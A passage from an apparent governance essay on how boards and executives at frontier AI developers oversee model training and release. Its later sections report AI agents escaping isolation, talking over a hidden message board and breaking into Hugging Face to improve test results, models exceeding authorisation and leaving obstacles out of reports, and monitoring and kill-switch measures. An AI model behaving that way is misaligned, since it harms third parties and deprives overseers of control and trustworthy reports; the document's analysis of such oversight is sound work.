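3. It points to misconduct similar to what later caused the harm.
4. It concerns more than a routine business risk.

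One set of warnings came close to being a red flag. Reports to the board in 2022 and 2023 described how Boeing's workers had been wrongly "stamping" steps and inspections as properly completed, and the later report added that efforts to fix the problem had not yet brought meaningful improvement. Zurn decided that this was not a red flag because managers were working on the problem. A board can therefore avoid liability even if a repair effort fails for years, as long as it honestly supports the effort.

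Yim and colleagues consider this a narrower view than the court had taken in other recent cases. In *Brewer v. Turner* (2025), a former lawyer at Regions Bank had warned its board that some overdraft charges were illegal. The directors investigated but allegedly let the charges continue for a year and a half while the bank found other revenue to replace them. The judge let that claim proceed. The distinction is sensible, since choosing to keep breaking the law for money is worse than failing to fix a problem. But it depends on the directors' motives, which are hard to prove if the minutes record only their concern.

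The reforms that followed the first Boeing lawsuit did not prevent the second accident, but the records they produced helped defeat the second lawsuit. Lauren Edelman's warning that judges may accept offices and written rules as evidence of compliance is relevant here. But Boeing's reforms were not just for show, since the company had repeatedly delayed production increases when it found defects.

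### Officers and their own areas

Directors can only oversee what officers tell them about. In 2023 the Delaware Court of Chancery held for the first time that officers owe a duty of oversight too, in *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation*. The shareholders had accused David Fairhurst, the company's global head of human resources, of ignoring signs of widespread sexual harassment and of harassing staff himself.

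An officer's duty covers the officer's own area. LexPlug's *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation Case Brief* explains that an officer must try in good faith to set up information systems for that area, and must deal with red flags or report them upward. A chief executive's area is the whole company. Officers, like directors, are liable only for bad faith.

Five weeks later the court dismissed the suit, including the claims against the directors (Simpson Thacher, *Delaware Chancery Court Dismisses McDonald’s Derivative Lawsuit On Demand Futility Grounds*, 2023), and Fairhurst never faced a trial. Because the directors no longer faced likely liability, the decision whether to sue him belonged to the board.

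### Who can bring a claim

That result follows from the kind of lawsuit involved. The directors owe their duty to the company, so the claim and any damages belong to the company. A shareholder can sue on the company's behalf in a derivative suit. But the board normally decides whether the company should sue, so the shareholder must first show that at least half the directors could not decide impartially. In oversight cases this usually means showing that those directors probably face liability themselves.

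The shareholder has to do this without the usual right to obtain evidence from the other side. Shareholders can demand certain company records before suing, and Boeing's shareholders obtained most of their material this way. Amendments in 2025 limited these demands mainly to formal documents, such as board minutes and the material directors received for their decisions. Shareholders are now much less likely to see emails or a test result that never reached the board.

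The 2025 amendments did not change the oversight duty, but they may make it harder to show that directors are biased. In June 2026 the Court of Chancery held that directors get a "heightened" presumption of disinterestedness if their board has classified them as independent under stock-exchange rules, according to Sidley's *Strayed from the Path*. The Delaware Supreme Court had already upheld the amendments' protections for deals involving a conflict of interest.

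Shareholders need a minimum stake to sue over a public benefit corporation's balancing duty, but that requirement does not seem to apply to an ordinary oversight claim. A small shareholder could probably bring one over failures that happened while they held their shares, so Anthropic's share sale in November 2026 greatly increased the number of possible claimants. But an oversight claim concerns harm to the company, so if a release hurt thousands of people and cost the developer nothing, the developer would have no loss to recover.

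People injured by the company cannot bring an oversight claim. The hospital patient who loses power in a cyberattack would have to rely on tort law or a public authority. Fortune (2026) reports that Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in June 2026, alleging that they had ignored safety warnings from inside and outside the company. The Florida Attorney General brought the case under a state law against deceptive and unfair trade practices, which does not require the state to own shares.

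If the company goes bankrupt, the administrator managing its remaining affairs can bring the claim, as happened after Teligent, a maker of generic drugs, collapsed. Ekiner and Felger (2025), in *Post-Bankruptcy Regulatory Compliance Claims Against Corporate Officers Stand after ‘Caremark’ Claim Challenge*, were not surprised that the claims against directors and two officers survived, because the administrator had better access to information than a shareholder would. If an AI disaster bankrupted a developer, an administrator could bring similar claims.

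### How often claims succeed

Courts used to dismiss almost every oversight claim before trial. More have survived since the Blue Bell ruling, including claims against directors of Boeing, Teligent and Regions Bank. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Ruling Could Encourage Toxic Culture Cleanup* (2026) describes another, about sexual misconduct, that survived in January 2026. Claims that survive usually settle. When a case against Meta's directors reached trial in July 2025, no shareholder had ever won by arguing that a board had completely failed to oversee the company, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Deal Cuts Short Landmark Test of Corporate Oversight Law*.

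The Meta case concerned Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that had obtained Facebook users' data. Shareholders sought at least $7 billion and settled for $190 million after one day of testimony. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Settles Cambridge Scandal for $190M* (2026) reports that insurers will pay. Insurance greatly weakens the threat of personal liability, but a director may still want to avoid years of litigation and cross-examination, and a settlement can force changes on the company, as Boeing's did.

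*How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026) noted in May 2026 that no Delaware court had yet decided an oversight claim about AI risk. The nearest suits concern copyright. In June a shareholder sued 14 of Microsoft's directors and officers in federal court, alleging that they had knowingly let the company infringe copyright to develop AI (The D&O Diary, 2026). A shareholder of the software company Adobe had brought a similar case in April (The D&O Diary, 2026). Neither case tests how a board must oversee a model that could cause severe harm.

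### Is severe AI risk "mission critical"?

The Safra Center for Ethics' *The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management* points out that Delaware's courts have not clearly defined "mission critical". The courts have applied the term to ice cream that could poison people and aircraft that could crash. In both cases the danger came from the company's main product, regulations covered it, and one failure could threaten the business as well as people's lives.

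There is a strong case that severe AI risk is mission critical for a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI. Each depends on its models, and if one helped someone carry out a deadly attack, the developer could lose its customers and its freedom to release new models. If the risk is mission critical, the board needs its own regular reports on it and cannot rely on managers to decide when safety is worth mentioning.

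The main objection comes from a 2009 decision about Citigroup, whose shareholders claimed that its directors had ignored warnings about the bank's exposure to risky mortgages. The court dismissed the oversight claim because taking financial risks was Citigroup's business, and a judge looking back could not say how much risk would have been right. Releasing an AI model also involves judging how much risk to take for how much benefit.

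The objection is especially strong when the danger is outsiders misusing a model. In 2022 the court dismissed a claim against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company whose product hackers had used to break into its customers' systems. It held that, unless a law requires otherwise, deciding how much to spend on preventing other people's crimes is a matter of business risk. The court took a similar view in 2026 in *Marchner v. B. Riley*. *Sidley Discusses Limits to Caremark Claims* (Sultanian, 2026) summarises that decision as focusing the duty on a company's own compliance. An AI developer's directors could argue that a cyberattack using their model was the attacker's crime and that the safeguards were a business decision.

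The best reply is that safety statutes have turned this from a business risk into a legal one. Directors can decide how much business risk to accept, but they may not let the company break the law. California's law requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. If a framework requires a certain safeguard to work before release, releasing the model without it is illegal. The board has to monitor whether the company follows its framework, and a report of a violation would be a much clearer red flag than a general warning about misuse.

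This reply makes a convincing case for a reporting system, since a developer whose board received no regular reports on the framework would look a lot like Blue Bell. It is less convincing about particular decisions, because developers write their own frameworks. Suppose a framework lets senior leaders release a model if they judge the remaining risk acceptable. A release after a failed test might then comply with the framework, and the directors could again call it a business judgement. A more precise framework exposes directors to more legal risk, so they have a reason to keep the framework vague.

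A further difficulty at OpenAI is that the Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation's board, while the company's own directors owe the company the duty of oversight. A shareholder could argue that these directors have left a critical risk to another organisation's committee. The directors would reply that most of them sit on both boards and hear the same reports. No court has considered whether this satisfies the duty.

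AI may also make honest oversight less effective. Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine* (2026) warns that a system able to improve itself could misrepresent its capabilities, influence its evaluators or change faster than anyone can review it. Matera is more confident, concluding on Oxford Law Blogs that the oversight duty survives AI intact if boards visibly engage with critical risks. These views are compatible because the legal test is whether directors tried to oversee the risks, and directors who tried hard can still receive false reports about a dangerous model.

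### The duty in the invented case

Suppose the developer in the invented case is a Delaware company whose framework required the failed safeguard to work before release, and state law required the company to follow that framework. The model then helps someone carry out an attack, and the company pays large fines. A shareholder sues the members of the board committee, the chief executive and the head of safety.

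The committee members would probably avoid liability. They had a briefing process, and the briefings did not mention the failed test. Even if they had seen the phrase "some remaining weaknesses, work in progress" before the launch, it probably would not have been a red flag, because it sounds like the ongoing problems that did not count as red flags at Boeing. The shareholder's best argument would be that the committee heard about releases only afterwards and let managers choose what to include in the briefings. That resembles Blue Bell, but any minutes showing serious discussion of safety would weaken the comparison.

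The chief executive's duty covers the whole company, but believing a misleading report is not bad faith. The shareholder could instead sue on the company's behalf for gross negligence, because the charter cannot excuse officers from such a claim. Section 141(e) does not clearly protect the chief executive, since it covers directors who rely on reports from officers and employees, but not officers who do the same. Still, approving a recommendation without asking about its weaknesses may be careless but not close to reckless, as gross negligence requires.

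The head of safety is in the worst legal position, assuming the job makes its holder an officer. This person knew that a required safeguard had failed, had a duty to report it upward and hid it because of the launch date, which would be hard to describe as good faith. But if the directors are unlikely to be liable themselves, they will decide whether the company sues, as at McDonald's, and they may prefer a quiet dismissal to a trial about how the company tests its models. They would also have to discover the edit first, and the records a shareholder can normally demand would contain only the edited version.

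The result changes if the engineer's original finding reaches the committee before the launch. Directors who then let the release go ahead to protect revenue would be knowingly allowing the company to break the law, and neither the business judgment rule nor an exculpation clause would protect them. If no law required the safeguard, the same directors could say they had considered and accepted the risk, and the court would probably dismiss the claim.

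## Who decides whether a model is trained, used or released

Directors usually leave release decisions to executives, who follow a procedure that the company wrote and can change. At OpenAI the chief executive makes the final decision after hearing from advisers whom the company's leadership appoints. Other developers give the decision to a pair of officials, an internal council or a group of senior managers. In 2026 OpenAI stopped training twice and withheld a finished model, which provides some evidence of how these powers work in practice.

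### OpenAI's procedure for a release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three dangerous capabilities: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research itself. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A High model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and a Critical model creates an unprecedented danger. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or badly injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. It requires safeguards before it releases a High model, and during development for a Critical one.

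A release goes through these steps:

1. Staff run automated tests of the model's capabilities and put the results in a Capabilities Report.
2. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), made up of leaders from different parts of the company, reads the report and judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. It can ask for more research first, such as tests by outside specialists.
3. If the model has crossed one, staff write a Safeguards Report. This describes the ways the model could cause severe harm, the protection against each, how well that protection works and how much risk remains.
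4. The SAG recommends release, asks for more evidence, or recommends stronger safeguards or a more limited release.
5. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and can accept the remaining risk.
6. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can review the decision and demand information. The board can reverse it.

The SAG also decides whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear. This power matters because a model outside the framework needs neither report.

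But the SAG has little power over the people it advises. OpenAI's leadership appoints its members for one-year terms and chooses its chair. Leadership can also make decisions without the SAG, so the group cannot "filibuster", as the framework puts it. This rule prevents a slow advisory group from holding up an urgent decision to withdraw a dangerous model, but it also allows the chief executive to release a model before the SAG has finished its work. OpenAI could have let its leaders act without the SAG only to stop or delay something.

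The SAG's members can give the chief executive advice and reasons, but the chief executive doesn't have to answer them and can decline to reappoint them. The SAG is therefore not a forum for the chief executive in Bovens's sense. OpenAI promises to document the SAG's reasoning and publish its own reasons for major releases, but the framework doesn't require the chief executive to explain to the SAG or the board any decision to reject the group's advice.

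In the invented case, three advisers voted on separate questions and recommended a release that none of them wanted. The SAG is less likely to make this mistake because it has to judge whether the safeguards are sufficient as a whole, and its chair makes the final decision if the group needs one. But the edited report could mislead it just as easily, unless a member asked to see the original test results.

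### The committee's requests for delay

The framework gives the SSC "visibility" into OpenAI's processes and leaves the power to reverse decisions to the full board. OpenAI wrote the framework before its 2025 restructuring, which gave the committee a contractual right to approve or block certain actions, so staff who consulted it in 2026 would have found an outdated account of who could stop a release.

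The best evidence of how the committee uses its power comes from the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Not For Private Gain quotes Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, testifying that there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". On many other occasions the committee asked for information or more data before its final review, which also delayed the model. Kolter said nobody had pushed back.

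This suggests that people above OpenAI's management examine models early enough to affect their release, and that the company's practice is stricter than its written rules, since the published framework doesn't require a final review by the SSC. But the account comes from the committee's own chair, and the public doesn't know which models it delayed, for how long or why. A "request" may also be weaker than an order. Because management agreed to both requests, nobody has seen what the committee would do if the chief executive refused.

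A committee's requests for data may be more useful than its formal requests. It can delay a release without accusing anyone of being reckless by refusing to finish its review until it has seen certain results. To do this well, its part-time members have to know which results to ask for.

### Astra and the rule for Critical models

The framework's strictest rule requires OpenAI to halt further development of Critical models until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had not specified any when it published the framework, as the critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out, but it expected to update the document before it had a Critical model.

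OpenAI determined on 7 August 2026 that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have critical cyber capabilities, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It paused part of its training and kept its largest planned run on hold. Eleven days later it announced that it would revise its safety framework, most of which dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It restarted the large run on 28 August, when it had not yet revised the framework.

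On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI concluded that the model did meet the Critical threshold. Given the right tools, Astra could find new security flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without step-by-step human direction. OpenAI said it was using safeguards including isolated testing environments, restricted access to networks and tools, and stronger protection for the files that make up the model.

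Not For Private Gain argues that OpenAI improvised these measures when it should have applied a standard written in advance. OpenAI could reply that the rule requires it to specify safeguards, but not in any particular document, and that it paused a lot of work in the meantime. That is a reasonable reading of the text. But the company's own leaders decided what counted as a halt, what counted as a Critical standard and when they had met it, so they could relax the rule in practice without formally changing it.

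Formally amending the framework is not much harder. The SAG reviews a proposed amendment and makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a delegate decides. The SSC and the board can intervene, but the framework doesn't require their approval in advance.

Another clause lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first conclude that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, then announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. The announcement is a useful check because outsiders can then challenge the change. But OpenAI still judges the effect on overall risk itself, while it is losing customers to the rival.

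OpenAI does not appear to have published the rewritten framework yet. On 28 September, it wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was "working on a framework to codify these practices". The November safety report on its GPT-6.2 models, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), still applied the High and Critical thresholds.

OpenAI has meanwhile changed its practice and described the changes in blog posts. Under the process described in one of them, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. This addresses a weakness in the 2025 framework, which concentrates on release. But the post says that decisions "may be reviewed" with the SAG, whereas the framework requires the SAG to assess every release that the framework covers. This may only be loose wording,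 but if OpenAI puts it into the new framework, managers will be able to choose when to consult the SAG.

A decision made without the SAG could break OpenAI's policy without breaking the law. California can enforce OpenAI's separate Frontier Governance Framework, but that framework doesn't give the SAG the job of judging thresholds and safeguards.

### The pauses of 2026 and the withheld model

The first pauses OpenAI imposed in 2026 affected internal use and research. It restored limited access to the model built for long tasks after adding tests and monitoring. It also halted research runs after the Hugging Face incident, then decided case by case which could resume.

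The two-week pause in August applied to reinforcement learning on models that OpenAI intended to release. OpenAI explains in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after one of them gained limited internet access.

Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said that researchers could not proceed with their work until it met the new requirements, for "as long as it takes", according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. So somebody at OpenAI has the power to stop valuable research and is willing to use it. But both training pauses came after a security failure, so they are better evidence that the company can react to an incident than that its procedures catch problems beforehand.

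It is also unclear who made the decisions. In its August announcement, OpenAI wrote that "we" had slowed down, but it didn't say who ordered the pause or whether the SAG and the SSC took part. If the pause had come too late, outsiders would not have known whom to question.

In late September, while training was still on hold, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within what users had authorised and for telling them what work it had done. According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Jain said a model that keeps going when it meets an obstacle is less lazy, but may also be more likely to exceed its instructions.

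This is stronger evidence of caution than the training pauses, because OpenAI gave up a product before it had harmed any customers. Beaumont's report for the Associated Press, *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, traces the decision to concerns raised by the company's researchers, which apparently reached the decision-makers and changed the outcome. The timing also suited OpenAI, since the announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump and the company was under pressure over the behaviour of its models.

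In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. The company's safety report, as Mowshowitz quotes it, found that the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it behaves as intended. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, which sounds similar to one of the reasons for withholding GPT-6.1. OpenAI may have had good reasons for treating the two models differently. The problem could have been milder in the later model, and the company had strengthened its monitoring. But the Preparedness Framework sets no pass mark for this kind of behaviour, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI applied the same standard to both models or lowered it for the later one.

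### Thirty minutes to clear an alert

OpenAI's 30-minute rule requires the safety, security and research teams to pause a run unless they can show that an alert is false. The rule also applies outside training. OpenAI requires the monitoring that produces these alerts for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as Sol, another of its models, use tools. For Astra, it requires this monitoring for any tool use.

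The rule lets the staff on duty stop a run, even an expensive one, without first persuading a manager that the danger is real. The people who want the run to continue have to show that it is safe, and if the argument is not settled within half an hour, the run is paused.

The rule gives the duty to three teams at once, so if nobody pauses the run, each team can say it expected another to act. Naming one person on each shift would solve this. The deadline is also looser than it sounds, because OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its system detecting something. Up to an hour could pass before the pause, even if everyone follows the rule.

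OpenAI's announcement doesn't say who may restart a run after an alert, and that could matter more than who can stop it. If a research manager can restart the run the next morning without new evidence, the night staff who stopped it have only briefly delayed it. The rule would be much stronger if restarting needed approval from someone whose job did not depend on finishing the run.

In November OpenAI added a central system called Control Room, which can cut off a model's output in any research job within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that the stop doesn't depend on the code written by the team running the job, so a badly written experiment can't get around it. OpenAI's automated monitoring can also give the instruction, without waiting for a person. If Control Room fails, no research job can get output from a model until the system is working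 again.

Control Room also prevents researchers from running a job in which a model acts as an agent unless the job is linked to an approved safety case.

### Safety cases as a duty to justify

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Feakins, Habli and Morgan define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power have long used safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extends the idea to AI companies, which should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or release.

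This is a version of Teubner's duty to justify, except that the company has to give its reasons before acting. A safety case has to state a conclusion and connect the evidence to it, which makes gaps easier to see than in a list of test results that readers have to interpret themselves.

Developers commonly argue that a model can't cause the harm, that safeguards would prevent the harm even if it could, or that the model is unlikely to attempt it. In the invented case, the developer would need the argument about safeguards, because the model can help with cyberattacks and the danger comes from its users. That argument would depend on the safeguard that failed its test. A reader who saw "some remaining weaknesses, work in progress" could ask which step of the argument was weak and whether the conclusion still held.

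However, the head of safety could have left the failed test out of the safety case as well. A company that writes its own case has an incentive to collect evidence for the conclusion it wants. Requiring a safety case does little good unless the person who approves it can see the original test results and is free to reject it. If the approver reports to the manager whose project is waiting for approval, the safety case may become a formality.

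OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It acknowledged that it was still far from full safety cases, which it called "an aspirational north star". Six weeks later it was requiring an approved "safety case" for each agentic research job. The documents behind these approvals may be much less rigorous than those used to approve an aircraft.

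Outsiders will examine some of OpenAI's evidence. In November the company signed agreements with the research organisations Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, depending on the assessment, the organisations will see unfinished versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and will talk to the staff responsible. Apollo is sending a team of six for four months to assess whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.

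Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of Sam Altman's September pledge to give outside evaluators the same access as employees.

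These assessors are closer than the SAG to being a forum in Bovens's sense, because they can question OpenAI, judge its answers and damage its reputation. But they were not given the power to stop a training run or a release, so if their report was negative, they would have to persuade someone else to act.

### How other developers divide the decision

Under Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, two people share the decision. In the May 2025 version, staff wrote reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards, and the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether to go ahead. They had to share their decision and the evidence with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before proceeding, but did not need approval from either. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) also lists escalation to the board and the Trust in high-risk cases.

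A named officer gives a board someone specific to question, and makes it harder for a chief executive to approve a release alone. The officer's independence depends on their other work. In 2025 Jared Kaplan held the post at Anthropic. He was also a co-founder and the chief science officer, so he helped lead the research that the policy was supposed to restrain.

Anthropic also made its policy harder to change than OpenAI's by requiring the board to approve amendments after consulting the Trust. In early 2026 the company still dropped its pledge to pause development, so the requirement constrains it only if the board is willing to refuse changes.

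When OpenAI paused training that August, Anthropic argued that its own guardrails prevented behaviour that might require a pause, according to Axios. Yet in July it had disclosed that its model Claude gained unauthorised access to outside organisations during testing. The incident doesn't prove that Anthropic should have paused too, but without the pledge, the company no longer has to justify its decision against a rule it set in advance.

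Google DeepMind's 2025 framework gives the decision to internal councils. When a model reaches an alert threshold, "appropriate corporate governance bodies" review and approve the plan for dealing with it. The framework's examples are the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. A council can draw on more expertise than one executive has. But the framework lets the company decide which council is appropriate, and a member of a group is harder to hold to account than an official who signs alone. None of the three councils can overrule Google's management.

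Microsoft's 2025 framework leaves the final decision to the executive officers in charge of its AI governance programme, or to their delegates. They receive an assessment of the model and a recommendation. Delegation is practical in a company of Microsoft's size, but it means the person who signs may be several levels below the executives named in the framework.

Under Meta's 2025 framework, a research or product team presents the remaining risks, reviewers from several disciplines examine them, and a leadership team approves the release or asks for more work. Meta's *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025) introduced the framework and defended open models, which people can use for free. A developer can't take back copies of a model that the public has downloaded, so a review after release would come too late. Meta's staff can argue strongly against a release, but Mark Zuckerberg can replace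 the leadership team and the board.

xAI's 2025 framework promised a risk owner for each main area of danger. This tells staff whom to contact about a cyber risk, for example. It doesn't establish that the risk owner can block a release, and Elon Musk controls the company that owns xAI.

The table compares five of these arrangements, based on the 2025 frameworks. The veto column also reflects each company's ownership and, for OpenAI, the powers the SSC received in the restructuring.

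| Developer | Who proposes | Who advises | Who decides | Who can veto | Who can waive or amend the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Staff, in two reports | SAG | Chief executive or a delegate | SSC or the board | Chief executive or a delegate, after advice from the SAG |
| Anthropic | Staff, in two reports | Internal and outside experts | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board | Board, after consulting the Trust |
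| Google DeepMind | Staff, in a response plan | Internal councils | One or more of the same councils | Google's chief executive and Alphabet's board | Google's management |
| Microsoft | Staff who assess the model | The same staff, in a recommendation | Executive officers for AI governance, or delegates | Board | Microsoft's management |
| Meta | Research or product team | Reviewers from several disciplines | Leadership team | Zuckerberg, through control of the board | Meta's management |

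In every row, the people who decide work for the company and depend on evidence that other employees prepare. OpenAI's SSC is the only body in the veto column that belongs to a separate organisation, though most of that organisation's directors also sit on the company's board.

### How the frameworks score

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published frameworks of twelve developers against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. It gave quotations and reasons for each of the 780 scores. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs that process.

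Several of the governance criteria bear directly on a release decision. A company should have a risk owner for each important risk, a management committee for risk, and a set procedure for deciding whether to go ahead (a "go/no-go" protocol). Others cover independent advice and challenge, audits, board oversight, the company's attitude to risk and its openness.

Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The median for governance was 20%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every governance criterion would have scored 75%, and this gap of 55 percentage points was the largest of any area. Governance should be one of the easier areas to improve, since a company can appoint a risk committee without first solving a scientific problem, and companies in other industries have appointed them for decades.

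The companies scored particularly poorly on independence. On having an executive risk officer, a senior manager whose main job is risk, Anthropic scored 75%. Microsoft, G42 and Cohere scored 25% for mentioning a related role, and the other eight, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, scored zero. Seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors, who check a company's work from within.

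Stelling and colleagues also found that most frameworks qualified major steps, such as pausing development, with phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate", and left it unclear who had the final decision or a veto. All twelve frameworks scored below 25% on defining how much risk the company would accept. These gaps make it difficult to hold an executive to the rules.

The percentages depend partly on judgement, as the researchers acknowledge. The benchmark comes from earlier work led by Siméon Campos, who also co-wrote the study, and another team might have chosen different criteria or weights. The researchers scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, so a company could gain points for a risk committee that rarely met. A company with a low score may still have safeguards, because the study assessed only documents. Kolter's two requests for delay, for instance, are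 evidence of oversight that a reader would not have learned about from OpenAI's framework.

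## How warnings reach the people who decide

A committee that can halt a release will only do so if someone gives it a reason. If no warning reaches the committee, its members can truthfully say they did not know, and Delaware law accepts this from directors who relied on their staff in good faith. An engineer who knew of the danger can say the decision was someone else's. Both excuses are reasonable, so nobody has to answer for what happened.

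A company can pass warnings up to the people who make decisions, through reports, auditors and hotlines. It can also let the staff who see a problem act on it themselves, as OpenAI did with its 30-minute rule for pausing training runs. Both approaches depend on someone recognising the warning. Before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, several groups of staff saw signs of trouble but did not realise how serious they were.

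### Three lines of defence

Large companies, especially banks, often organise this flow of information in three lines of defence. Operating teams, which build and sell the product, are responsible for the risks they create. Risk and compliance staff set rules for the operating teams and monitor and challenge their work. Internal auditors check whether everyone else's controls work, and report to the board rather than to the managers they examine. The Institute of Internal Auditors set out the model in a 2013 position paper and revised it in 2020. The model's main advantage is that if an operating team plays down a problem, the risk staff or the auditors may still report it to the board.

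Jonas Schuett, a researcher on AI governance, adapted the framework for AI developers in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023). In his version, research and product teams would manage the risks of their own AI models, specialists in areas such as risk and compliance would support and challenge them, and an internal audit team would assess the whole arrangement for the board. Schuett expected this arrangement to reveal risks that no team was covering and practices that did not work.

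In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2024), Schuett argued that dangerous capabilities can appear without anyone predicting or noticing them. The board therefore needs to know whether the company is looking for them properly and what it has found. Auditors could also take reports from whistleblowers. Schuett acknowledged that audits slow work down, that senior managers can compromise the auditors' independence, and that an auditor may lack the skill to spot a bad practice.

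In the invented case, the head of safety received the engineer's test result and also told the advisers how strong the safeguards were. If those jobs had been divided between an operating team and independent risk staff, someone else would also have seen the result. An internal auditor could have found the edit too, but perhaps only months later, because auditors mostly examine past work.

Many banks had three lines of defence before the 2008 financial crisis. The UK's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded in 2013 that the model had created a "wholly misplaced sense of security". Responsibilities had become blurred, and risk, compliance and audit staff lacked the status to challenge the people making the money. AI developers could easily run into the same problem, since anyone able to challenge a frontier research team could probably get a more prestigious job on it. The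 low scores for internal audit in Stelling and colleagues' study suggest that developers also have little experience with the three-lines model.

### The warnings before the Hugging Face attack

In May and June 2026, OpenAI was training several research models that it did not intend to release. It later tested one of them and GPT-5.6 Sol on their ability to attack software. AI agents running on these models were supposed to work separately and without open access to the internet. They found ways to communicate and get online, then broke into Hugging Face's systems to get better test results. OpenAI gave its account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and in a longer technical report published the same day.

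In late May, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using an improvised message board and noticed agents reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI has not said which team this was or whom the team told.

On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on its research network. Responders traced it to agents taking a cybersecurity test and found them using a message board and moving through the network. The on-call staff advised that stopping the test "was not required".

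On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out an internal software service. The next day, responders discovered that the agents had gained administrator-level control of it. They took the service offline, fixed the weaknesses they knew about and rebuilt it. But the leaders in charge of the response did not know about the message board or understand why the agents' communication mattered, even though the on-call staff had found the board eight days earlier. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

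The agents were back on the internet the next day, and they compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had been attacked. OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, contacted the company the next day to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Another alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate and start shutting down the tests. On 20 July, OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents and told Hugging Face. It told the public a day later.

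OpenAI's staff were able to stop the tests in July once they understood the problem, so the tests didn't continue in June because staff lacked the power to stop them. The on-call staff may have thought the June alert was routine, since the models were supposed to be attacking software. In early July, the responders fixed a security flaw in one service. They seem to have treated the problem mainly as that flaw, although it was also evidence that the models were escaping OpenAI's control. OpenAI has since acknowledged that this kind of behaviour doesn't always fit its usual categories of safety and security incident.

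The published account also makes it hard to say who should answer for these decisions. The word "advised" suggests that the on-call staff gave someone else a recommendation, but OpenAI doesn't say who that was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the staff as making the decision themselves. OpenAI hasn't said who approved restarting the tests on 7 July either.

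OpenAI already had a system that monitored models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it did not run the system on these tests. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Deciding which models to monitor is therefore also a safety decision, and someone needs to be responsible for it.

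OpenAI later replayed the agents' recorded activity through an expanded version of the monitoring system. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The replay probably makes the system look better than it is, because OpenAI had improved its monitors using lessons from the incident. It also can't show whether staff would have acted on the alert. In a real incident that September, the system flagged a model's unauthorised internet access within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

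### Who at OpenAI knew

Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI in September 2026, accusing the company of letting the tests continue even though it knew its agents were out of control. Hawley called this reckless, and Stanciuc (2026) argues in *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* that OpenAI's own timeline supports that description.

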